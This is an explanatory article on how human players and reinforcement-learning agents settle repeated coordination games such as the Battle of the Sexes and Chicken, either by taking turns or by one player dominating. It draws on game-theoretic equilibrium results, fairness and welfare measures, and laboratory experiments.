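# Taking turns or dominating: how people and learning agents settle repeated conflicts over who gets the better outcome

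## The games, and the two ways to settle them

In game theory, the Battle of the Sexes is a two-player game with two coordinated outcomes. Each player prefers a different one, but both would rather have either than fail to coordinate. It is also called Bach or Stravinsky, after two friends who want to attend a concert together but like different composers. When the same two players play repeatedly, they can take turns getting the better outcome, or one can get it every time while the other gives way. Economists and psychologists have long studied which pattern people settle into, and computer scientists now study the same question in programs that learn by trial and error.

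Lau and Mui (2005), in *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems*, use the standard story. A wife and a husband want to spend the evening together. She would rather see a ballet, he would rather see a football match. Whoever gets the preferred evening in company earns h, the companion earns a smaller amount l, and both earn 0 if they end up at different events. With h = 4 and l = 1, and her payoff written first, the game looks like this:

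| | Husband: ballet | Husband: football |
|---|---|---|
| **Wife: ballet** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Wife: football** | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. It is an equilibrium for both to go to the ballet, because the husband earns 1 there but would earn 0 alone at the football. It is also an equilibrium for both to go to the football, because the wife earns 1 there but would earn 0 alone at the ballet.

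There is also an equilibrium in which both players randomise, each going to their own favourite event with probability q. Going there earns 4 points if the other gives way, an average of 4(1 − q). Giving way earns 1 point if the other does not, an average of q. A player will randomise only if these averages are equal, which happens at q = 0.8. (In general, the odds of going to one's own favourite are h to l.) At q = 0.8, the couple meet on only 32% of evenings and earn 0.8 each on average, less than the 1 that the disappointed partner earns in either of the other equilibria. If the same 5 points were split 3 and 2, q would fall to 0.6 and each would earn 1.2. Lau and Mui call the ratio h/l the degree of conflict for this reason. They note that several economists treat the randomising equilibrium as the logical prediction for a single meeting without communication, even though both players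 earn little, because identical players have no basis for deciding who should give way.

A player insists by going for their own preferred outcome and yields by going along with the other player's. The couple coordinate when exactly one of them insists. If both insist or both yield, the round is a miscoordination.

In the Battle of the Exes the players have to avoid each other. Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, imagine two former partners who take their coffee breaks at the same hour in a town with two coffee shops, one better than the other. If they run into each other, neither enjoys the break. In the high-stakes version of the experiment that Hawkins and Goldstone built on this story, the better option paid 4 cents and the worse one 1 cent:

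| | B: better shop | B: worse shop |
|---|---|---|
| **A: better shop** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **A: worse shop** | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |

Here insisting means heading for the better shop. This table is identical to the married couple's when both are written in terms of insisting and yielding, so the equilibria are the same: A always gets the good coffee, B always does, or each player heads for the better shop four times in five and they usually collide. *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners* (2019) also treats the two games as equivalent, provided both players commit before they move.

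Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Biologists call it Hawk-Dove or the snowdrift game. It differs from the other two because yielding together is a decent result. By custom its four payoffs carry letters: T for insisting while the other yields, R when both yield, S for yielding while the other insists, and P when both insist, with T > R > S > P. With T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0:

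| | B: yield | B: insist |
|---|---|---|
| **A: yield** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A: insist** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The equilibria without randomising are again the two in which exactly one player insists. Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium when the game is played once, because either driver could raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by insisting. In the randomising equilibrium, each driver insists half the time and earns 2 on average. The games are similar enough that *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry* (Lau and Mui, 2011) studies turn-taking in the Battle of the Sexes, Chicken and several other games with a single model.

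### Two meanings of "asymmetric"

All three games are symmetric because, if the moves are labelled "insist" and "yield", A and B could trade places and face the same payoff table. But in each coordinated outcome, one player gets 4 and the other gets 1. In *Achieving Intertemporal Efficiency and Symmetry through Intratemporal Asymmetry*, Lau and Mui (2003) study symmetric games like these, where the largest joint payoff comes from an asymmetric outcome. Turn-taking suits such games well because players who swap roles each round get the same total over two rounds.

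"Asymmetric" can also mean that the payoffs differ between the players. Suppose the wife still earns 4 at a shared ballet but the husband earns only 2 at a shared football match, and each earns 1 at the other's event. Taking equal turns now gives her an average of 2.5 an evening and him 1.5. The couple would earn the largest total by going to the ballet every time, because an evening there is worth 5 to the pair and an evening at the football only 3. They would earn the same as each other, an average of 1.75, by going to the ballet one evening in four. In the symmetric game, strict alternation gives equal turns, equal payoffs and the largest total. Here the couple have to choose between them, and anyone who calls an outcome fair has to say whether they mean equal turns or equal payoffs.

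### Ten rounds of the same conflict

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who introduced the Battle of the Sexes in 1957, doubted that repeated play would look like a series of one-shot games. They guessed that after some preliminary jockeying the players "would settle on a pattern of alternation" (quoted in Lau and Mui).

Alternation, or turn-taking, is a convention in which the players swap the favoured role from round to round. In a dominance convention, the same player gets the favoured outcome every round and the other yields. In a signal-based convention, which game theorists call a correlated equilibrium, both players let a public random event decide who is favoured. Hawkins and Goldstone illustrate this by replacing the two coffee shops with carts that park at two spots, with chance deciding each morning which cart goes where. If the exes pick different spots and each always goes to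 the same one, they never meet, and the morning's draw decides who gets the good coffee.

Hawkins and Goldstone score such patterns with two numbers. Efficiency is the players' joint payoff as a share of the most they could have earned together. The fairness ratio is the number of times the player who won less often got the better outcome, divided by the number of times the other player did, so 1 means equal and 0 means complete dominance. The table below gives both numbers for ten rounds of the Battle of the Exes with payoffs 4 and 1. Each letter shows who got the 4, and a dash marks a round in which the players chose the same shop. The signal-based and random rows each show one invented sample. In the random row, each player picks a shop by tossing a private coin.

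| Pattern | Rounds 1 to 10 | A earns | B earns | Efficiency | Fairness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | A B A B A B A B A B | 25 | 25 | 50/50 = 1 | 5/5 = 1 |
| Dominance by A | A A A A A A A A A A | 40 | 10 | 50/50 = 1 | 0/10 = 0 |
| Signal-based | A B B A B B A B A B | 22 | 28 | 50/50 = 1 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Random play | A – B – – B A – B – | 11 | 14 | 25/50 = 0.5 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

Efficiency is the same whether one player always gets the good coffee or the two take turns, so on its own it cannot distinguish dominance from alternation. The fairness ratio distinguishes them completely. For the signal-based pair, the ratio depends on luck in a short run, since ten fair draws split exactly five to five only about a quarter of the time. In the long run the ratio approaches 1, and each player's expected payoff before a draw is 2.5, the same as the average under alternation. Random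 play also looks moderately fair in this example, but its lower efficiency distinguishes it, since players who flip separate coins choose the same shop half the time.

Even together, the two numbers do not reflect the order of wins. If A took the good coffee in the first five rounds and B in the last five, the pair would score 1 and 1, the same as under strict alternation, although B would have waited half the game for a turn. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *The Coordination Gap* with a standard called Perfect Alternation, which requires each of n players to win exactly once in every run of n consecutive rounds. They trained simple learning agents on a related game in which a lone winner takes the whole prize. The agents' total rewards were often nearly equal, with a ratio above 0.9, yet on the main measure of rotation they scored 34% to 74% below players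 who moved at random. A high fairness score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for random play. Hawkins and Goldstone account for the order of wins with another measure, surprisal, which is how unpredictable the next outcome is given earlier ones and is low when the pattern is stable.

Fairness figures from different papers are not always comparable either. Some researchers divide the lower earner's total by the higher earner's instead of counting favoured outcomes. Dominance in the table then scores 10/40, or 0.25, but the same behaviour would score 0.5 in a game with payoffs of 2 and 1. Papadopoulos and colleagues leave any player who never wins alone out of their ratio. This makes sense for large groups, where one such player would otherwise reduce the score to zero, but with two players it would give complete dominance a perfect score of 1.

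### When taking turns pays in Chicken

In the Battle of the Sexes and the Battle of the Exes, mutual yielding pays nothing, and a pair who want equal payoffs without waste have to share out the favoured role somehow. Chicken offers another fair solution, which is to yield together every round. Each player then earns R. Alternation gives each player T in one round and S in the next, an average of (T + S)/2. So alternation is the better fair solution only when

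(T + S)/2 > R.

With R = 3 and S = 1, the answer turns on how much a player gains by winning. Average payoffs per round, A's first, are:

| | Both yield | Alternation | Dominance by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T = 4** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 | 4, 1 |
| **T = 6** | 3, 3 | 3.5, 3.5 | 6, 1 |

Drivers who take turns earn a sixth less than they would by both swerving when T is 4, but when T is 6, drivers who both swerve earn a seventh less than they would by taking turns. The fairness ratio can't be used for this comparison because players who both always yield never win a favoured outcome, which makes their ratio 0/0. Only their earnings show that they are equal.

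*How individuals learn to take turns*, by Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues, writes the condition as T + S > 2R and conjectures that players develop alternating cooperation where it holds and simultaneous cooperation where it fails. It also explains that earlier classifications of games overlooked the condition because they recorded only the ranking of the four payoffs, as 4, 3, 2 and 1. With these numbers, T + S in Chicken is 4 + 2 and 2R is 2 × 3. The two are equal, so the case in which alternation pays more never appears. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, by McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), uses the same threshold to decide which behaviour counts as both fair and efficient. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Business* (2012) calls the game "Weak Chicken" when winning and yielding add up to no more than yielding together (7 + 1 against 4 + 4), and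 "Strong Chicken" when they add up to more (10 + 1 against 4 + 4). An experiment on "Chicken" can therefore test either turn-taking or mutual restraint, depending on the payoffs.

The condition compares payoffs but doesn't account for the temptation to deviate. While both drivers yield, either could gain T − R in the current round by holding course. Under alternation, neither driver can gain in the current round by deviating, whatever the value of T.

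### Conventions, and agents that learn them

Most of this research relies on the philosopher David Lewis's account of convention. Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2018) summarise it in two properties in *Modeling the Formation of Social Conventions from Embodied Real-Time Interactions*. A convention is self-sustaining, meaning that people keep to it as long as they expect others to. It is also largely arbitrary, because another regularity would have solved the problem equally well. Driving on the right, for example, has both properties.

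Alternation in the Battle of the Exes easily qualifies as a convention. A player who insists out of turn gets 0 instead of 1, and the pair could equally well have started with the other player's turn. Dominance is just as self-sustaining, since the player who always yields would also get 0 instead of 1 by insisting. It is less clearly arbitrary, because the obvious alternative to dominance by A is dominance by B, and the players are unlikely to find the two equally acceptable. Hawkins and Goldstone still count dominance as a convention, which is sensible because the losing player can't do better in the current round by acting alone.

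A reinforcement-learning agent typically starts such a game without knowing its payoffs. In each round it observes a state (whatever information its designers let it see), picks an action and receives a reward, and it gradually learns to pick the actions that have led to more reward. In Q-learning, the simplest common method, the agent keeps a table with one number for every pair of state and action. Each number is the agent's estimate of all the reward that will follow from taking that action in that state, with later rewards counting for less. After each round the agent moves the number for the action it just took towards a target, which is the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The learning rate sets how far the number moves. If the estimate was 2, the target is 4 and the learning rate is 0.3, the new estimate is 2 + 0.3 × (4 − 2) = 2.6.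 The agent takes the action with the highest number except when it picks one at random, which it does to find out how much reward the other actions bring. The agents of Papadopoulos and colleagues chose at random 90% of the time at the start and 0.4% of the time by the end.

Whether agents can take turns depends on what their state contains. Freire and colleagues give their agents the result of the previous round: high reward, low reward or tie. Two such agents can alternate by following the rule "after the high reward go low, after the low reward go high". An agent whose state never changes has only one entry per action, so once it stops experimenting it makes the same move every time. Two agents of that kind can settle into dominance, where one always insists and the other always yields, but they have no way to represent a turn. Memory alone does not produce turn-taking. Papadopoulos and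 colleagues also trained agents that could see who had won the previous round, and these too rotated less than random players did.

In other models, the learner has no table and adjusts its whole strategy at once. McAvoy and colleagues mostly use memory-one strategies, which set the probability of each move for every possible outcome of the previous round. A learner they call selfish tries a small change to its strategy and keeps the change only if its own payoff rises, regardless of the other player's payoff.

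Many of the agents in this literature are independent learners, which means each learns from its own rewards and treats the other agent as part of its surroundings. Those surroundings change because the other agent is learning too. If A happens to insist more often early on, B learns to expect more reward from yielding than from insisting. B then yields more often, and A gets even more reward from insisting. Neither agent's reward depends on what the other receives, so the learning doesn't take into account that one is getting 4 and the other 1.

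## What equilibrium theory says about taking turns and dominating

In the Battle of the Exes, alternation and dominance are both equilibria of the repeated game because each round of either pattern is an equilibrium of the one-shot game. Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, shows that the players don't need punishment to sustain either pattern. If both ignore any deviation and continue with the schedule, the deviator loses a round's payoff and gains nothing afterwards. The argument works for any schedule of favoured roles, such as strict alternation, favouring A every time, or favouring A in the prime-numbered rounds and B in the rest.

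It also works however little the players care about the future. Game theorists measure how much players care about the future with a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff for each round a player waits for it. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 4 in the next round is worth 3.6 now. δ can also represent the chance that there will be another round, in which case δ = 0.9 means the game lasts ten rounds on average.

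Turn-taking is harder to sustain in some other games. Lau and Mui describe two fishermen who choose between a good spot and a bad one, and who split the value of a spot if they both go there. If the spots are worth 4 and 1, a fisherman whose turn it is at the bad spot could earn 2 by joining the other at the good one. If both would then crowd into the good spot in every later round, keeping to the schedule is in his interest only if δ is at least 0.5. In Chicken, getting both drivers to keep yielding also requires patience, because only a later loss can deter a driver from insisting.

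Both conventions are stable at every δ, so stability can't explain why a pair would end up with one and not the other. Randomising forever, as in the one-shot equilibrium, is also stable. By the folk theorem, patient players can sustain in equilibrium almost any average payoffs that are jointly possible and give each player at least what they could secure alone. Theorists therefore need something besides stability to explain which equilibrium players select.

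### How identical players get started

Luce and Raiffa guessed that players would settle on alternation, and thought that the players could "signal to each other via their choice patterns on previous plays" (quoted in Lau and Mui). In the first round, however, there are no previous plays, and identical players have no basis for starting in different roles.

Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, explain the difficulty by imagining an adviser who makes a public recommendation. The adviser wants one player to insist and the other to yield, but the players have no names or other distinguishing features that both of them know about, so the adviser has to give both the same rule. If the rule leaves nothing to chance, both players make the same move in the first round. They then have identical histories, so they make the same move as each other in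 every later round.

The solution is for each player to randomise independently. Eventually one insists while the other yields, and their histories then differ. The players can now follow the same rule, such as "do what the other player did last time", and go to different shops. Bhaskar, and Kuzmics and colleagues, call this breaking the symmetry.

Whether real players face this problem depends on what they know about each other. The couple in the ballet story don't face it, because one is a wife and the other a husband. Kuzmics and colleagues observe that a commonly known difference like this is enough for an adviser to tell two players apart. Bhaskar recalls an example from biologist John Maynard Smith in which two animals contest a resource. They can avoid a fight if the owner always stands firm and the intruder always retreats, even when ownership doesn't affect the payoffs. A pair with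 a label like this can begin either convention, turn-taking or domination, in the first round without losing any payoff. The results below are about pairs without such a label, including strangers at anonymous computer terminals.

### Turn-taking with independent randomisation

Lau and Mui combine the randomising and the alternation in a single strategy, which they call "turn taking with independent randomizations". Both players follow the same steps:

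1. In the first round, insist with probability p and otherwise yield.
2. If both players made the same move, randomise again with the same p.
3. Once one player has insisted and the other has yielded, copy the other player's last move in every later round.
4. If anyone departs from the resulting sequence, randomise as in the one-shot equilibrium from then on. With payoffs of 4 and 1, this means insisting with probability 0.8.

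Copying the other player's last move produces turns because the player who just insisted now yields, and the player who just yielded now insists. Copying would not work as an opening rule, since two players who had both insisted would both insist again. The exact punishment in step 4 makes little difference. Lau and Mui get the same p and the same payoffs if a deviation merely sends the pair back to step 2. A third version, which restarts the alternation with the deviator yielding, also deters deviation.

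That leaves p. Let V be what each player expects to earn per round while the matter is still unsettled. Let V(win) be what a player expects from the moment of being the first to insist successfully, and V(lose) what the other player expects from the same moment. All three are averages that give less weight to later rounds, scaled so that a steady payoff of 1 counts as 1. With payoffs of 4 and 1 and δ = 0.9, alternation gives

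V(win) = (4 + 0.9 × 1) / (1 + 0.9) = 2.58

V(lose) = (1 + 0.9 × 4) / (1 + 0.9) = 2.42.

A player will randomise only if insisting and yielding are equally good. A round in which both make the same move pays nothing and leaves the players where they were, one round later, which is worth 0.9V. So V has to satisfy two conditions at once:

insisting: V = p × 0.9V + (1 − p) × V(win)

yielding: V = p × V(lose) + (1 − p) × 0.9V.

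The solution is p = 0.585 and V = 2.26. The players coordinate in any round with probability 2 × 0.585 × 0.415, or about 0.49. The most that both players can average is 2.5, so they lose only about a tenth of it to the opening rounds. These values match Lau and Mui's tables, which list a probability of 0.58 and a payoff of 90.42% of the maximum for payoffs in the ratio 4 to 1 and δ = 0.9. Lau and Mui also prove that for each discount factor, exactly one such p exists.

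In a second version of step 3, the first player to insist successfully keeps the better shop permanently. Bhaskar calls this a bourgeois convention because past success becomes a property right. V(win) is now 4 and V(lose) is 1. Solving the same two conditions gives p = 0.968, so the chance of coordinating in any round falls to 2 × 0.968 × 0.032, or about 0.06. Each player expects just under 1.00 per round. The table compares these two cases with a pair who swap roles every five rounds and a pair who never settle.

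| After the first coordinated round | V(win) | V(lose) | Chance that a player insists before then | Chance of coordinating per round | Average wait in rounds | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate every round | 2.58 | 2.42 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 2 | 2.26 |
| Alternate every five rounds | 2.89 | 2.11 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 3 | 2.06 |
| First winner dominates for good | 4 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 16 | 1.00 |
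| Keep randomising as in one round | – | – | 0.80 | 0.32 | – | 0.80 |

If δ is the chance of another round, the average game lasts ten rounds, but two players who fight for permanent dominance take sixteen rounds on average to settle who dominates. Only about 40% of such pairs would coordinate even once before the game ended, compared with about 90% of pairs who expect to take turns.

### Why a fight for dominance consumes the gains

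Once one player has won, dominance is as efficient as alternation, so the whole loss comes from the contest beforehand. Rearranging the two conditions shows what drives it:

odds of insisting = (V(win) − 0.9V) / (V(lose) − 0.9V).

Lau and Mui's degree of intertemporal conflict is the ratio of what the winner gains from settling now to what the loser gains. In a single round it is 4 to 1. Alternation reduces it to about 1.4 to 1, because the player who yields in one round will insist in the next. If the first winner keeps that role forever, the ratio rises to about 30 to 1, and both players insist almost every time.

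The yielding condition also limits what each player can expect before the contest is settled. It makes the expected payoff V an average of V(lose) and 0.9V, so V must be smaller than V(lose), the eventual loser's payoff. If the winner gets permanent dominance, the loser gets 1, so each player expects less than 1, although a settled pair would have 5 to share. Under alternation the loser gets 2.42, so the expected payoff can be higher, at 2.26.

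More patience doesn't help players who fight for permanent dominance. At δ = 0.99, the two conditions imply about a 0.7% chance of coordinating in each round and an average wait of around 150 rounds. The longer wait offsets the players' greater patience, so their expected payoff stays just under 1. In Lau and Mui's table, the same increase in patience raises the payoff for players who will alternate from 90% of the maximum to 99%.

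Lau and Mui divide the benefit of turn-taking into two parts. Compared with randomising forever, alternation raises each player's expected payoff from 0.80 to 2.26. Of this gain, 0.41 comes from both players insisting less often and 1.05 from no longer randomising after the first success. For permanent dominance, the same division gives a gain of 0.84 from ending the randomising and a loss of 0.64 from insisting more often, so the pair end up only 0.20 better off than if they had never settled.

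Longer turns cause a milder form of the same problem. Lau and Mui prove that the more rounds each turn lasts, the more often both players insist on their preferred outcome at the start, and the less they earn. They offer this as a reason why swapping every round is the natural form of turn-taking, and note that permanent dominance is the case where the first turn never ends.

### Equality as a by-product of efficiency

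Bhaskar made the basic argument with only two rounds. Take payoffs of 4 and 1 again, with no discounting. If the players make the same move in round one, they can only randomise in round two, which is worth 0.8 to each. If they coordinate in round one and plan to swap roles, each ends with 5 whoever went first. Neither has a reason to prefer winning round one, so both insist half the time, and each expects 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.9. If they plan to repeat the first outcome, the winner ends with 8 and the loser with 2. Both then insist six times in seven, and each expects only 1.83.

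The argument implies that a small conflict of interest can make coordination easier. In a game of pure coordination, where both players earn 1 whenever they choose differently, repeating the first success and swapping after it are worth the same. Players can't work out which of the two to follow, so they face a new coordination problem. Bhaskar notes that earlier work by Crawford and Haller left this choice open. A small conflict of interest, such as two exes who are avoiding each other both slightly preferring the same coffee shop, removes the problem because swapping is then strictly better for both players.

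Bhaskar finds the same ranking in a two-round Chicken, although the better convention need not produce more coordination there. The payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. If two drivers expect the first winner to keep dominating, both insist in round one and each earns 2 in total. If they expect to swap roles, both yield in round one and each earns 5. Neither pair coordinates in the first round, but the prospect of swapping removes the reason to insist. The published article, *Egalitarianism and efficiency in repeated symmetric games* (2000), concludes more generally that efficient symmetric equilibria must be egalitarian. In *Symmetric Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Resource Allocation*, Cigler and Faltings (2014) extend the same scheme, in which agents randomise first and then follow a convention, to many agents and many resources.

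"Egalitarian" here refers to the value of the whole stream of payoffs, and for impatient players this doesn't mean taking turns. At δ = 0.5, the best arrangement is for the first winner to take 4 once and then yield forever. The loser of the opening contest therefore dominates for the rest of the game. Receiving 4 today and 1 in every later round has a discounted average of 2.5, the same as receiving 1 today and 4 in every later round, so neither player has a reason to fight over the first round. The waste in the earlier example came from giving the permanent prize to whoever insisted first.

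When players are more patient, each round of delay matters less to them, but the contest over who gets the favoured role lasts longer. Kuzmics and colleagues prove that the first effect doesn't outweigh the second, at least when players use the same probabilities in every round before the first success. No discount factor allows such players to get close to an efficient but unequal division, and as δ approaches 1, the only efficient payoffs that remain possible are equal ones. For the extreme case where the favoured role yields 1 and the other yields 0, they also show that in any symmetric equilibrium, very patient players can't expect more than three quarters of the total from ending up in either role.

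Equal payoffs follow from each player's interest in reaching an agreement quickly, and none of these results assumes that anyone cares about fairness. The proofs do require a distinction between equality before the symmetry breaks and equality after it. Two players who fight for permanent dominance by the same rule have the same expected payoff at the start, so their contest is fair in the same sense as a lottery with equal tickets. Alternation also gives them nearly equal payoffs after the symmetry breaks.

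The payoffs are not quite equal, because the player who starts with the better shop always stays slightly ahead, 2.58 to 2.42 in the example. Among the sequences that come closer, Kuzmics and colleagues pick out the Thue-Morse sequence, which begins A B B A B A A B and grows by repeating everything so far with the letters swapped. For sufficiently patient players, it divides the payoffs more evenly than any pattern that repeats at a fixed interval. But at δ = 0.9, even a perfectly even division would raise the expected payoff only from 2.26 to 2.27. The sequence is also hard to carry out, because no strategy with a finite number of internal states can produce it. Alternation needs three states: randomising, about to insist, and about to yield. Kuzmics and colleagues prove that no strategy with fewer states is efficient for patient players, and they propose that players would settle on taking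 turns because it is simple. They report that most of their experimental subjects did take turns.

This explanation requires a lot of foresight, because players have to know before the first round which convention will follow and work out how hard to fight for the first success. Bhaskar assumes that rational players will coordinate on the best symmetric equilibrium if there is only one, but acknowledges that much of the literature on learning does not assume this. He also suggests that players with limited reasoning may manage only bourgeois conventions. If they still foresee this, they will fight harder at the start and have more trouble coordinating.

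### When the payoffs differ between the players

In the games so far, the two players could trade places without changing the game. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies a Bach or Stravinsky game in which they can't. If both players choose Bach, the first earns 4 and the second 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each earns 2. If they choose differently, both earn 0. Both coordinated outcomes are still one-shot equilibria, so the players can sustain any schedule of the two, but they may disagree about which schedule is fair.

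A welfare function is a rule that ranks joint outcomes. Stastny and colleagues compare three. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the payoffs, egalitarian welfare is the payoff of the worse-off player, and Nash welfare is the product of the payoffs. Each reaches its maximum (in bold) at a different outcome.

| Schedule | First player | Second player | Sum | Worse-off player | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
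| Always Bach | 4 | 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Always Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Half of each | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

When the players alternate, they get equal turns, but the first player earns twice as much as the second. They earn the same only if they choose Stravinsky every time. Because Stravinsky is the second player's preferred outcome, always choosing it is by definition a dominance convention, with a fairness ratio of 0. Counting how often each player gets their preferred outcome therefore leads to the opposite conclusion about fairness from comparing their earnings.

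In a symmetric game this disagreement doesn't arise. Stastny and colleagues call a welfare function impartial if swapping the players' labels doesn't change its value. In the symmetric Bach or Stravinsky, every impartial welfare function recommends tossing a fair coin that both players can see, and alternation gives the same average payoffs. Unequal games don't always produce a dispute either. If the two coordinated outcomes paid (15, 10) and (1, 11), the first would have the higher sum, minimum and product, and the second player could cite no impartial principle in favour of the other outcome.

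In the game with (4, 1) and (2, 2), whether the three rules conflict depends on how one compares the players' points. Doubling the second player's payoffs changes the outcomes to (4, 2) and (2, 4), a symmetric game where alternation satisfies all three rules. Because this doubles every product, it doesn't change which schedule has the largest product, but it can change which has the largest sum or the highest minimum. If the payoffs are money and a dollar counts the same for both players, the conflict is real. If they are each player's private measure of satisfaction, one first has to justify treating one player's point as equal to the other's.

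Maximising the product doesn't generally lead to equal turns, however. In the earlier example, the couple earned 4 and 1 at the ballet but only 1 and 2 at the football, and no change of units makes that game symmetric. The product is largest when they go to the ballet five evenings in six. This schedule differs from both the one with the largest sum and the one with equal payoffs, and none of the three has the couple taking equal turns.

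Romero and Zhang (2018), in *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games*, treat equal turns as a separate principle, Equal Opportunity, alongside Efficiency and Equal Payoff. In one of their games, the first player's favoured outcome pays 20 and 0, the second player's pays 0 and 10, and each player loses 1 if they fail to coordinate. Efficiency means choosing the first player's outcome every time, for an average of 20 and 0. Equal Opportunity means alternating, for an average of 10 and 5. Equal Payoff means choosing the first player's outcome once for every two rounds of the second's, which gives each player an average of 6.67 but makes the joint total a third lower than under Efficiency. Equal Payoff is also harder to carry out than alternation. If the first player's favoured outcome paid 50, the players would need a cycle of six rounds to earn equal amounts,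 while alternation would still take two. Simplicity, which helped to single out alternation in symmetric games, therefore favours equal turns over equal payoffs here.

Unequal payoffs have one advantage, because they make the players' roles different. An adviser can refer to "the player who could earn 4", and the pair can start in different roles without randomising. *Beyond Hawks and Doves* (2024) reports that inequality between players made coordination easier in an extended Hawk-Dove game, although most earlier studies had found that inequality hindered coordination or made no difference. But even a difference that both players can see helps only if they draw the same conclusion from it. Suppose the first player always chooses Bach because it gives the larger total payoff, and the second always chooses Stravinsky because it gives both players the same payoff. Each follows an impartial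 principle, but both earn 0 in every round. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, and it can arise between separately trained agents whose designers chose different welfare functions.

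## Human experiments with simultaneous choices

Strangers who play the Battle of the Sexes only once often fail to coordinate. Romero and Zhang cite miscoordination rates of up to 60% in one-shot experiments from the 1990s by Cooper and colleagues and by Straub. Two players would fail that often if each independently insisted on their preferred outcome 72% of the time. Sibly, Tisdell and Evans (2015) point out in *Turn-Taking in Finitely Repeated Symmetric Games* that choices in such experiments come close to the randomising equilibrium. A player who yields in a single round cannot be repaid, because there is no later round.

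When pairs of people play many rounds together and see each result before choosing again, many pairs take turns. McKelvey and Palfrey had pairs play for 50 rounds in 2001, and Myung and Romero (2010) cite that experiment and one from the 1970s by Rapoport, Guyer and Gordon as evidence that players often learn to alternate. The rate varies widely. Sibly and colleagues report that Kuzmics and colleagues found turn-taking in 93% of their two-player observations. In Sibly and colleagues' own experiment at the University of Tasmania, 16 pairs played 30 rounds for payoffs of 20 and 10. Ten pairs took turns, defined as swapping roles at least four times in a row. In the other six, one or both players insisted on the better outcome at least three quarters of the time, which could mean either dominance or deadlock.

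The lowest rate of alternation comes from the California Institute of Technology, where Arifovic and Ledyard (2018), in *Learning to Alternate*, had 20 pairs play 40 rounds for payoffs of 15 and 9. By the end, 40% of the pairs were alternating, 30% were repeating one coordinated outcome and 30% were doing neither. Arifovic and Ledyard had tried to recruit people with little experience of games that reward turn-taking, which may explain part of the gap with other studies. They also classified each pair by its last four rounds, so a pair that swapped roles every five rounds could count as dominance. Something like this happened in 16% of their experiments, so true dominance may have been rarer than 30%.

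### When yielding is a sacrifice

In the Battle of the Sexes, a player who expects the other to insist does best by yielding. Cason, Lau and Mui (2012), in *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game*, studied a harder case, the game in which two fishermen split the catch if they go to the same spot. According to field research they cite, fishermen in Turkey do share fishing spots by taking turns. The experiment compared two versions of the game. In both, the players' payoffs total 140 when they choose different spots, but in the high-conflict version the good spot is much better and the bad spot much worse.

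| Payoffs per round | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Both insist on the good spot | 49 each | 60 each |
| One insists, the other yields | 98 and 42 | 120 and 20 |
| Both yield | 21 each | 10 each |
| Average under alternation | 70 each | 70 each |
| Cost of yielding to a player who insists | 7 | 40 |
| Gain from alternating instead of both insisting | 21 | 10 |

Insisting earns more in the current round whatever the other player does. Dominance isn't an equilibrium, even in the repeated game, because a player who always yielded would earn 42 or 20 a round but could secure at least 49 or 60 by always insisting. The main alternative to taking turns is therefore for both players to insist in every round. The experiment measures how often people avoid that outcome, but it can't show how often they would choose taking turns over dominance if both were stable.

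The participants were 192 students at the University of Hong Kong. In each of 12 sessions, eight students played the low-conflict version and eight the high-conflict version. Each student played seven repeated games, one with each of the other students in their group of eight. After each round an experimenter rolled a ten-sided die, and a 0 ended the game, so the chance of another round was always 9/10. Games lasted ten rounds on average, with a median of seven. Alternation is an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least 1/7 with low conflict or 2/3 with high conflict, so it was an equilibrium in both versions.

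Cason and colleagues looked at games that lasted more than four rounds, since shorter ones leave little time to establish a pattern. In these games, 40% of the low-conflict pairs took turns, compared with 19% of the high-conflict pairs. Players in the remaining pairs nearly always insisted. Pairs that began to alternate rarely stopped, doing so in only 9 of all 664 games.

Lau and Mui's strategy, in which players randomise until they coordinate and then alternate, correctly predicts that low conflict produces more turn-taking. But it predicts too much turn-taking in the early games of a session and too little between partners who have both taken turns before.

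### What earlier experience does

That second error reflects the largest effect in the Hong Kong data. The share of pairs that took turns depended heavily on whether the players had managed it with someone else earlier in the session:

| Players who had taken turns before | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 7% |
| One | 28% | 24% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

The degree of conflict made a statistically significant difference only when neither player had this experience. High conflict seems to reduce turn-taking mainly by making a first success less likely, so fewer people have one to build on.

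However, experience was not randomly assigned. People inclined to take turns were more likely to have done so before, and two such people would probably have alternated anyway. This must explain part of the 100%. It can't explain why turn-taking became more common during the session, because the same eight people were playing each time. Turn-taking rose from 18% of pairs in the first game to 52% in the last two in the low-conflict groups, and from 4% to 24% in the high-conflict groups.

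Sibly and colleagues found much less learning. In their experiment, 32 students played 14 rounds with each of five partners in turn. Again, insisting earned more in the current round whatever the other player did. Across the five games, 9, 8, 8, 10 and 10 of the 16 pairs took turns, a small rise that was not statistically significant. But more than half of the pairs took turns in the first game, so these students had less to learn than those in Hong Kong.

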